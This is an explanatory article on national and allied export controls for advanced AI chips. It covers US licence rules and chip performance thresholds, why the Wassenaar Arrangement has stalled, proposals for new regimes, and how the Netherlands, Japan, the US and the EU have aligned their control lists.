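# Allied and national export controls on advanced AI chips when the international regime is blocked

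## What are AI chip export controls, and who can impose them?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which sensitive goods, software and technology may leave its territory, who may receive them and for what purpose. States have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to advanced AI chips, the data-centre processors that supply the compute, or processing power, for training and running AI models, and to the machines that make these chips. China was the main target. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls on chipmaking machines.

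States usually agree on such additions through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that keeps common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use items. The group decides by consensus, and since 2022 it has failed to adopt several major proposals, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in June 2026. Individual states therefore impose the chip controls under their own laws.

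### Licences

An export control usually requires exporters to get a licence, which is government permission to send an item to a given destination, user or use. It is rarely an outright ban. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system for dual-use items. The exporter first works out which entry on the control list describes the item, then whether that entry requires a licence for the destination, and then whether the customer or the customer's plans trigger a further requirement.

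Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence depends heavily on a review policy it publishes in advance. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no default. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced AI chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. For other destinations where it required a licence, it set a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in the Gulf therefore also faced a presumption of denial.

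A government can change how it reviews licence applications without changing the licence requirement itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 exported from the United States to China and Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

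Some exports need no individual licence. A licence exception allows a class of shipments that meet set conditions. For example, the 2023 rule created one that let exporters send certain weaker data-centre chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting for a 25-day review. BIS can also name a trusted company as a "validated end-user", which may then receive specified items without a new licence application each time.

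Before November 2026, advanced AI chips needed a US licence for export to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the US, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. A sale to a Chinese company's German subsidiary needs a licence, although a sale to a German company in Germany ordinarily doesn't.

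### Item, user, use and service

The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, sorts the relevant US controls by what they attach to.

A list-based control applies to an item, whoever the buyer is. Under the US list entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, a chip that crosses the performance thresholds needs a licence for export to China whether the buyer is a university, an online retailer or a weapons laboratory.

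An end-user control restricts exports to particular customers. BIS keeps the Entity List of organisations whose activities it judges contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, and exports to them need a licence. Huawei, which designs AI chips, is on the list, as are the memory maker YMTC and the chip-equipment maker Naura. A supplier may need a licence to send Huawei a chip that it could send to another Chinese customer without one.

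End-use controls depend on what the customer will do with the item. In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items that would help produce advanced chips in China, which then meant logic chips at 16 nanometres or below and certain dense memory chips. A company could ship an American valve without a licence to a Chinese factory that makes simple chips for cars, but would need a licence to ship the same valve to a factory that makes AI processors. The November 2026 rule applies the same approach to AI chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies.

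Finally, a service control restricts what people do, even where no controlled item changes hands. Under the "U.S. persons" rule, an American engineer who services a machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory needs a licence, even if every part of the machine is foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that such help could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS points out that this judgement was novel, since the rule had traditionally dealt with direct support for such weapons. In 2023 BIS said the rule does not cover clerical work, published technology or fundamental research.

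### Who decides

Legally, all of these are national controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement and three related regimes, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology, are informal groups that issue no licences and prosecute nobody. Members agree on lists and guidelines and then write them into their own law. SIPRI stresses that each state keeps the right to decide what its controls contain.

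Export controls are usually classified by how many states have agreed to them. A multilateral control is one that a whole regime has agreed to. A plurilateral control is agreed by a smaller group of like-minded states, and the main case is the reported arrangement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) is another example. It added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to the US list to match controls that partner countries had introduced. A unilateral control is imposed by one state alone, as the American chip controls of October 2022 were at first. A control can change category without any change to its text if other states copy it.

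Export controls differ in principle from trade sanctions. According to SIPRI, export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and international security, while trade sanctions target a state or an organisation to change its behaviour. The American chip controls fit neither description well. They use technical thresholds and licences, as export controls do, but they target particular countries, mainly China. The Trump administration has also used export controls as leverage in trade negotiations with China, which makes them look more like sanctions. The difference matters to allies because a government that can legally impose controls only on security grounds may struggle to copy a measure that looks like trade policy.

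### Who holds which part of the supply chain

Making an advanced AI chip involves companies in several countries. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the leading designs. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the newest generation of lithography machines, which print circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Japanese and American companies make much of the other equipment, for etching, coating and inspecting the silicon. Japan is also strong in specialised chemicals, and Germany provides the optics inside ASML's machines. The consulting firm Accenture, cited by CSIS, estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders about 70 times before the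 chip reaches its buyer.

No government can close every route to advanced chips by regulating its own exporters. Acting alone, it can cut off supply only at stages of production where no other country offers a substitute. The Netherlands can withhold EUV machines, for which China has no other supplier, but it cannot control exports of finished processors from Taiwan. The United States can stop sales by Nvidia and American toolmakers, but if a Japanese company sells a comparable etching machine, the Chinese factory still gets its equipment and the American toolmaker loses the order.

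After the October 2022 controls took effect, a US official told Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. The United States has responded partly with diplomacy and partly with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods because they were made using US technology.

### How the rules measure a chip

Control lists need a number that separates an AI processor from an ordinary one. The US rules use two, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

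Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The legal formula for this is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS counts "multiply-accumulate" steps, the basic steps of AI arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count each such step as two operations. It includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and a chip with 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

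Take Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on sparsity, a shortcut for data in which half of the values are zero. The rules ignore that speed and use the "dense" figure. A rough outside check on the result comes from the news site TechCrunch, which calculated that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

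Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts, so a designer cannot dilute the figure by attaching a slab of older circuitry. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres:

performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

A data-centre chip falls into the stricter tier of entry 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100's figures are more than three times each of these thresholds. A second tier covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips, and a separate line of the entry covers high-bandwidth memory.

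BIS added performance density to the test in 2023 because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by wiring together more, smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600, a third of the main threshold, now falls in the stricter tier if its die is no larger than about 270 square millimetres.

Thresholds also determine how much performance a buyer gives up by staying within them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia data-centre chips at 23.6 to 1, and estimated that recent changes in US policy could shrink it to 3.54 to 1. The case-by-case band of January 2026 limits chips to 21,000 TPP and also limits memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 fall within both limits.

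### What the controls are for

The official aim of the controls is military. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it sought to restrict China's ability to modernise its armed forces, and to prevent or limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It was concerned that AI models trained on such chips could be used for purposes such as automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyberattacks.

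The controls have also had a wider aim from early on, which is to keep the United States ahead in AI generally. "No way are we going to let them catch up," said Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, in December 2023. When the November 2026 rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would help protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). There is also a commercial aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) paired the new restrictions with a commitment to the global adoption of American technology, which means selling large numbers of chips abroad.

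These aims can require different controls. If the aim is to keep chips out of a missile laboratory, the end user matters most, and even a small diverted shipment is a failure. If the aim is to preserve the lead, China's total compute matters most, and a civilian chatbot company is as much a target as the army. In the January 2026 conditions, the ban on military use serves the first aim, while the cap on volume and the priority for American customers mostly serve the second.

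Under either aim, a control may stop the buyer from getting the item at any price, or only delay access until the buyer finds or builds another source. Stopping access requires a supplier without a substitute, and ASML's EUV machines are the closest example. When access is only delayed, even a few months matter. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

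A control may also raise a buyer's costs without stopping access. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 falls outside both tiers of entry 3A090 at any performance density, and about ten of them match one H100 in peak performance. The buyer can still train a large model with these chips, but has to pay for the extra chips, cabling and electricity, and loses some speed in moving data between chips. If a Chinese laboratory pays a smuggler twice the list price for an H100, that is equally good evidence that the control has failed to stop access and that it has raised the cost.

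## Why can the Wassenaar Arrangement not agree on controls for advanced chips?

Any one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members can block a new entry on its control list, and by most outside accounts Russia has done so repeatedly since 2022. Even if Russia had left, the arrangement would not have matched US aims, because its members control listed items whoever the buyer is, while the United States wants its allies to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from China in particular.

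### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet bloc, and later applied it to China. Its members, who eventually numbered 17, had a common adversary and could block one another's exceptions to the controls. For example, France needed the other members' consent to let a French company sell a listed computer to Poland as an exception.

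CoCom closed in 1994, when the bloc it had targeted no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, held its first plenary in Vienna in April 1996, but delegates could not reach consensus on every issue and suspended the meeting until July, according to the Arrangement's own history. The 33 founding members included Russia and several other former targets of CoCom's controls. China applied to join in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its proliferation record and the application stalled, according to SIPRI. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is not a member either, although it keeps similar controls.

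The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in its founding document, the Initial Elements, that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". They also gave up the power that CoCom members had to veto one another's sales. The Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, points out that a Wassenaar member may approve a sale that another member has refused. A veto can now stop only a joint decision, such as adding an item to the control list.

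### How an item gets onto the list

A member government proposes a control by drafting a technical description of the item, usually with performance thresholds. Specialists from the member governments then negotiate the wording in the Experts Group. They consider, among other things, whether the item is important to military capabilities, whether countries outside the Arrangement can supply it, and whether they can specify it clearly. The plenary, which normally meets once a year in December, makes the final decision, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

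Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so a single delegation can block a proposal. Its sponsors can redraft the entry and try again at the next plenary, a year later. A new technology can therefore take up to three years to reach the list, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Chip controls can become outdated sooner than that. BIS set its first thresholds for AI chips in October 2022 and had to redesign them a year later. If a government had proposed the first version to Wassenaar at the same time, members might have adopted it in 2025, about two years after BIS had replaced it.

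The other members cannot remove a state that obstructs them. According to CSIS, Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and any decision to expel would need the agreement of all 42 members, including that state. Russia has good reason to stay, because each new entry it lets onto the control list could become another item that other governments refuse to sell it. By 2023 a coalition of 39 states was embargoing arms exports to Russia and Belarus, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2024), and many of the same governments also restrict dual-use exports to Russia.

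### What passed and what failed after 2022

After each plenary, the chair publishes a page or two on the results. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) covers the plenary that ended on 1 December 2022, the first since 2019 because of the pandemic. Members adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated the entry for high-performance computers.

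A year later they adopted a control closer to chips, on equipment for producing "certain electronic components", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), though the chair did not say which components. In 2024 they added controls on technology for making the metal powders that some 3D printers use, and clarified an existing entry on coated wafers for chipmaking, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024).

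The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports no new controls, whereas there had been some in each of the previous three years. Members revised entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer considered militarily significant. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

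None of these chairs mentioned a failed proposal, so accounts of those come from outsiders. SIPRI found that in 2023 the three regimes to which Russia belongs had trouble agreeing on new list categories, and even on plenary statements and the appointment of chairs. According to the 2026 edition of SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto kept Wassenaar from agreeing on several additions to its control list. *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), in the trade journal WorldECR, reports on a European Parliament research briefing about the technologies that Russia had blocked and the EU then listed for itself, including quantum computers, advanced computing chips, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors.

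It is hard to verify that Russia blocked the controls, because Wassenaar members negotiate in confidence and there is no public record of who objected to what. The European Commission was careful at first. Its 2024 white paper on export controls referred to "reports" of Russian blocking, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), and a factsheet issued at the same time blamed only "certain members" (European Commission, 2024). EU governments were more direct in May 2024, when they discussed controls that states had agreed multilaterally "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", a phrase quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). These governments are not neutral about Russia, but nearly all of them are Wassenaar members and had delegates at the negotiations.

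The two sets of accounts are compatible. Russia evidently does not block everything, since it allowed controls on submarine motors and supersonic flight. A plausible reason it treats advanced chips differently is that it depends on imports for them and for the machines that make them, though nobody outside the negotiations can confirm this.

### Would Russia's absence have been enough?

Without one member's objection, Wassenaar would probably have come close to agreeing on the list entries themselves. During 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and Japan, among others, put national controls on quantum computers, advanced semiconductors or both. SIPRI credits Wassenaar with hosting the discussions that led to such controls. Officials and lawyers call this approach "Wassenaar minus one" because states adopt what the group would have agreed if one member had not objected. According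 to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), the EU has used the approach as a legal basis for separate entries on its own list.

Still, far fewer states acted in 2024 than the 41 that would have had to agree. India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa also belong to the group, and there is no public evidence that they would have accepted an entry on AI chips.

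Russia's absence would have changed little for controls aimed at China. If Wassenaar had listed advanced AI chips in 2022, South Korea would have required a licence to export them to China, but it could have granted every application. The American rules go much further, with a presumption of denial for the most sought-after chips, the Entity List and curbs on American engineers. Members could hardly adopt a joint policy of refusing exports to China while the Initial Elements rule out controls directed against any state.

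Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export control policy at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, argued to the Senate in February 2023 that governments built the current regimes to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, not for strategic competition (*Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*). He added that the old system relied on distinguishing civilian uses from military ones. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces, makes that much harder.

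Wolf also said that the October 2022 rule covered the advanced computers that help to design weapons, the chips in those computers, the machines that make the chips, the parts of those machines, and the people who service them. Each step back along this supply chain weakens the link with a particular weapon, and so weakens the case for listing the item under Wassenaar's criteria. The stated goal of US policy had also changed from staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips to keeping "as large of a lead as possible", as Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Advisor, put it in September 2022. Wassenaar must not be directed against any state, so it cannot easily serve that goal, even with different members.

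### The American pullback

The United States has put less effort into Wassenaar since 2025. On 27 March 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his staff that the multilateral system was "less effective and less relevant" and that BIS should shift resources from bodies such as Wassenaar to competition with China. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) describes a recording of his remarks. One official at the meeting said BIS had recently paused approvals for travel to the regimes' meetings. Kessler replied that he was reviewing whether the trips were worth the money and had not formally rejected any. A month earlier, in written testimony for his confirmation, he had called international cooperation important to effective export controls.

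Kessler objected mostly to how long talks take. He put the American technological lead over China at "something like 18 to 36 months" and did not want to spend 12 of them in talks. That is a reasonable objection to a listing process that can take three years, since it could outlast the lead. But he was also ending BIS's work in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the United States and the EU, and he spoke just as impatiently of talks with Japan, even though Russia has no veto in either channel.

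Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025), "We need greater cooperation with partners on export controls, not less." A year later, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reported that BIS had restricted travel to Wassenaar, sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost experts who had negotiated earlier deals. These changes cannot explain the failures of 2022 to 2024, but they make future success less likely because proposals need specialists to argue for them in the Experts Group.

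### Expulsion or a new regime

Expelling Russia would be the most direct remedy but the least practical. Russia would have to vote for its own removal, and CSIS found few precedents in other international bodies. One was the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela in 2016. CSIS also warned that an attempt could alienate other members, and that the group could lose several of them instead of only Russia. The other members could in theory dissolve the group and re-establish it without Russia, but many countries rely on the Wassenaar list in their domestic law and would have to amend that law first.

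Wolf's proposal avoids this problem by leaving Wassenaar in place. In a 2022 article, "COCOM's Daughter", he and Emily Weinstein, then a colleague at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for an additional regime. A core group of allies would use it to adopt the traditional controls that Russia blocks, and to coordinate on matters outside the existing mandates, such as economic security and human rights.

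Wolf's case rests partly on the limits of what the allies could do under existing arrangements. European governments had to use sanctions law to restrict exports to Russia in 2022 because their export control laws generally did not let them act outside the regimes. Wolf also observed that the reported deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines did not cover Dutch or Japanese engineers who help Chinese factories, and created no counterpart to the Entity List.

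In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled items that Wassenaar had not listed, so CSIS overstates the legal limits when it holds that they cannot do this. But a government that acts without a regime's decision has more difficulty justifying its controls to its parliament and exporters, and a new regime would help with that.

Wolf reported nine objections to a new regime that officials and other experts had raised with him. Some were that export control staff were already overstretched and that no country had a clear idea of what the regime should cover or who should join. The political objections were that China could portray the regime as a rich countries' club that hoards technology, that it could retaliate against members that depend on its market, and that many allied officials dislike naming particular countries at all. Some respondents preferred temporary coalitions,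 or thought the effort should go into reforming Wassenaar.

The objection about incentives looks hardest to answer, because an ally may see little reason to join a body that would mainly add restrictions on its own companies. Wolf wants common controls partly so that foreign toolmakers cannot take orders that American ones have to refuse, but this would benefit American industry at the expense of toolmakers in countries such as Japan. He called the objections valid but not insurmountable and left detailed answers to later work.

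He proposed a more modest first step, ten standards that the G7 could endorse for national export control agencies. Under these standards, each government would acquire the legal power to control unlisted items quickly, restrict particular countries and end users, and punish violations with civil and criminal penalties. Governments would also promise not to use the controls for protectionism.

Wolf warned in 2023 that the allies' cooperation over Russia would fade unless they built it into their laws and institutions. Two years later, BIS was abandoning its regular talks with the allies. Yet proposals to replace the regimes have gained little support, as SIPRI noted in 2026.

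### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT bars states from exporting nuclear material to countries that lack the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's proposal, an international AI agency would set safety and security standards for training the most powerful models. Members of the agreement would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

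He would build the scheme in stages. Producers would first give each chip a unique identifier and report transfers to a registry, which could start with only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then randomly check that chips were at their registered locations. Later chips would carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location from how long they take to answer a signal. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the last stage.

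The main advantage of Belfield's proposal over Wassenaar is that few states need to agree. Belfield counts five: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. Compliant states could also keep buying chips, which partly answers the question about incentives raised by Wolf's plan, at least for buyers. Belfield argues that sellers such as the Netherlands and South Korea, once they regulate powerful AI at home, will not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts their rules.

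He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, that it would divide states into those that may have the technology and those that may not, and that China could see it as hostile. He replies that the existing controls already create the same incentives for smuggling and rival industries. On China, he argues that the controls cut off all access to advanced chips, whereas his agreement would let states regain access if they accept verification. That contrast has weakened since 2024, because BIS relaxed its review policy for some chips in January 2026.

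The larger difficulty is that governments would first have to regulate powerful AI at home and create the agency that certifies it, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades. The chip controls might eventually take the form he proposes, but his plan offers no quick way around a Russian veto.

### National controls, with Wassenaar as a forum

Governments have mostly adopted controls nationally or in small groups, rather than create a new regime, and they continue to meet through Wassenaar in Vienna. Wassenaar still has an audience among non-members that a new regime would need years to build. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, described its control lists as a "public good" open to all countries and said that it holds regular discussions with 45 non-members. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan have adopted similar controls without being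 members.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI argued in June 2026 that the legitimacy of the export control regimes is at risk. In their account, regime controls are legitimate because they apply to every destination and rest on shared security reasons. India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them, and joined only later. If powerful states now use export controls against a chosen rival, or trade them away in tariff talks, other countries have less reason to believe that the controls protect anyone except the states that impose them. China has already responded with its own export controls. States that act outside the regimes also bypass the shared work of assessing technologies and exchanging information, which took decades to develop.

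In his testimony, Wolf rejected as false the charge that a small group is hoarding technology. He wanted a new regime partly to pass ordinary non-proliferation controls that Russia's membership prevents. His testimony suggests that the Wassenaar Arrangement also has a legitimacy problem, because Russia can block controls on technology with military uses while it wages war on another member.

SIPRI's argument also applies to some national controls more than others. A French or Canadian control on quantum computers that follows a text discussed in Wassenaar and covers all destinations departs from the regime's procedure but keeps to its principles. SIPRI's objection is strongest against the American presumption of denial for exports to China, which departs from both.

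So far the damage is hard to see in the regimes themselves. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle them in 2025, and the regimes continued to make small updates to their lists. The damage is also hard to attribute to one cause, because the Russian obstruction and the American chip controls date from the same year.

SIPRI suggests that members could draw China closer, for instance by reviewing its old application to join, though it admits that this would be very difficult now. Membership might give China a reason to align its controls with the common lists, but under the consensus rule China could also veto any new entry on chips.

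## How do allied countries adopt matching controls without a decision of the regime?

Allied governments have matched each other's controls without a Wassenaar decision in three ways. In 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan privately agreed on controls for chipmaking machines, and each applied them under its own law. In 2024 a larger group added nearly identical items to their national control lists, and the United States let exporters ship those items to those countries without a licence. Since 2025 the EU has added items to its common list because its member states accepted commitments that Wassenaar as a whole had not. All three methods have produced lists of items that need a licence, but none obliges a government to refuse a particular sale to China.

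### The 2023 bargain over chipmaking machines

After October 2022, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still supply Chinese factories that their American competitors could no longer supply, so American officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports too. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in early 2023, but they never published its terms, so outsiders know it mainly from the rules that followed.

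Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, so it needed no new legislation. The Netherlands issued its Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors in June 2023. As an EU member, it had to work within the EU's dual-use regulation, and Article 9 lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. According to CSIS, the Dutch government cited that article.

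Article 9 required the Netherlands to notify the European Commission and the other member states, but not to get their consent. The article limits the reasons a government can give, and preserving a technological lead over China is not among them, so the Dutch government had to justify its controls as a matter of public security.

The Dutch rule did not single out China. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that national lists under Article 9 apply to exports to all destinations outside the EU's customs territory unless an entry specifies otherwise. A Dutch company therefore needs a licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan as well as to China, and officials can treat the two destinations differently only when they decide on an application. The shared licence requirement made the bargain easier to reconcile with Wassenaar's principle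 that controls should not target any state.

A deal among three governments is much easier to negotiate than one among 42. But the terms are unpublished, so the public cannot check whether the parties are keeping to them, and nothing public commits the governments to update their lists together. The United States revised its controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, while the Netherlands widened its own in September 2024. Wolf pointed out at the time that the deal also left out the engineers who service the machines.

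The Dutch control also had a weakness inside the EU, because goods move freely between member states. A dealer could buy a listed machine in the Netherlands, take it to a member state with no such control and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned of this kind of loophole in 2024 and called for "one set of uniform EU controls".

Under Article 10 of the regulation, the Commission publishes a compilation of national control lists, and any member state may then require a licence for an item on another member's list. This lets a government match another member's control, but it does not give the whole EU the same list. The first compilation, in 2023, contained only Dutch and Spanish lists, which included some chipmaking devices and quantum computers, according to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary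 of national control lists* (2023).

### Matching lists and an American reward

The next round of controls involved more countries, and several acted before the United States. In CSIS's timeline for 2024, France acted on 2 February, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia. The United States published its rule on 6 September, and the Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls on 7 and 8 September respectively. Norway followed in October and said that effective control depended on as many countries as possible introducing the same measures.

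These governments could write similar entries because their specialists had already discussed the texts in Wassenaar. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the items in its September rule as "not currently controlled by the relevant multilateral regime". It also acknowledged that US law requires it to keep seeking their adoption by the regime, so the national lists were, at least officially, temporary.

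In the American rule, BIS created a "900 series" of entries for items that partner countries also controlled. They include quantum computers, equipment that works close to absolute zero, certain metal 3D printers, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips. BIS also revised some existing entries for chipmaking equipment. The rule requires a licence to export any of these items anywhere in the world, including to allies. But License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lifts the requirement for countries that control the same item in equivalent technical terms.

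In late 2024, an American company could export one of the listed dry-etching machines to Spain without a licence, because Spain had an equivalent control. The company needed a licence to ship the machine to South Korea, but BIS would presumptively approve it. BIS would consider an application for Malaysia case by case and presumptively deny one for China.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides eligibility for its licence exception item by item. *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), last modified that December, listed 14 countries besides the United States as eligible for at least one item. Only Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands were eligible for every item. All 14 qualified for quantum computers, but only those five qualified for the 3D printers on the list. An American company could send a quantum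 computer to France without a licence, but needed a licence to send a separate cryogenic cooling system.

South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify for any item on the list, although they are central to chip production. BIS softened the effect with a general licence that allowed existing work on gate-all-around transistors with allied countries to continue.

The reward is modest because most Wassenaar members already benefit from a presumption of approval, so the exception mainly saves their suppliers from applying for a license and waiting for approval. That may be enough to encourage a government that was already planning to adopt the control, but it is unlikely to persuade one that expects to lose valuable sales in China.

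License Exception IEC does not cover entry 3A090, which lists AI chips, so a government that copied the entry would gain nothing under the exception. BIS would also have little to offer most of the 14 countries in return, since their own companies can ordinarily buy these chips without a US licence.

CSIS saw the exception as a possible basis for a new multilateral approach, since countries can join one item at a time without a treaty or secretariat. It also warned that the United States might return to unilateral, "long-arm" measures if partners did not adopt equivalent controls. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would increase pressure on allies to align.

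### The EU's 500 series

The EU needed a different route because the Commission cannot add items to the common list at will. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that, under Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation, changes must conform to "obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes or by ratifying treaties. In practice, the Commission had updated the list by copying in what the regimes had decided, so an item that Russia blocked in Wassenaar did not reach the EU list either.

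Wassenaar had not adopted certain additional items, but the European Commission treated the EU member states' commitments to control them as sufficient. According to the recitals of the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted these further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

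The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day. It was the first to include items that the regimes had not agreed, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These items form the "500 series", named for the 5 that is the third character of their code. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* notes that the law applies directly in every member state, without national legislation.

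The member states repeated the process the following year. They notified the Commission of further commitments on 15 April 2026, and Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November. Each round took five to eight months from commitment to binding law, whereas a new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years.

An exporter might still argue that states did not accept a commitment "as members" of the regime if they made it outside any regime decision. The Commission evidently disagrees, since its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists commitments "to control additional items uniformly" alongside regime decisions as grounds for updating the list. The report also covers the expiry of the Commission's amending power, which the regulation granted for five years from September 2021, and argues for a tacit five-year extension.

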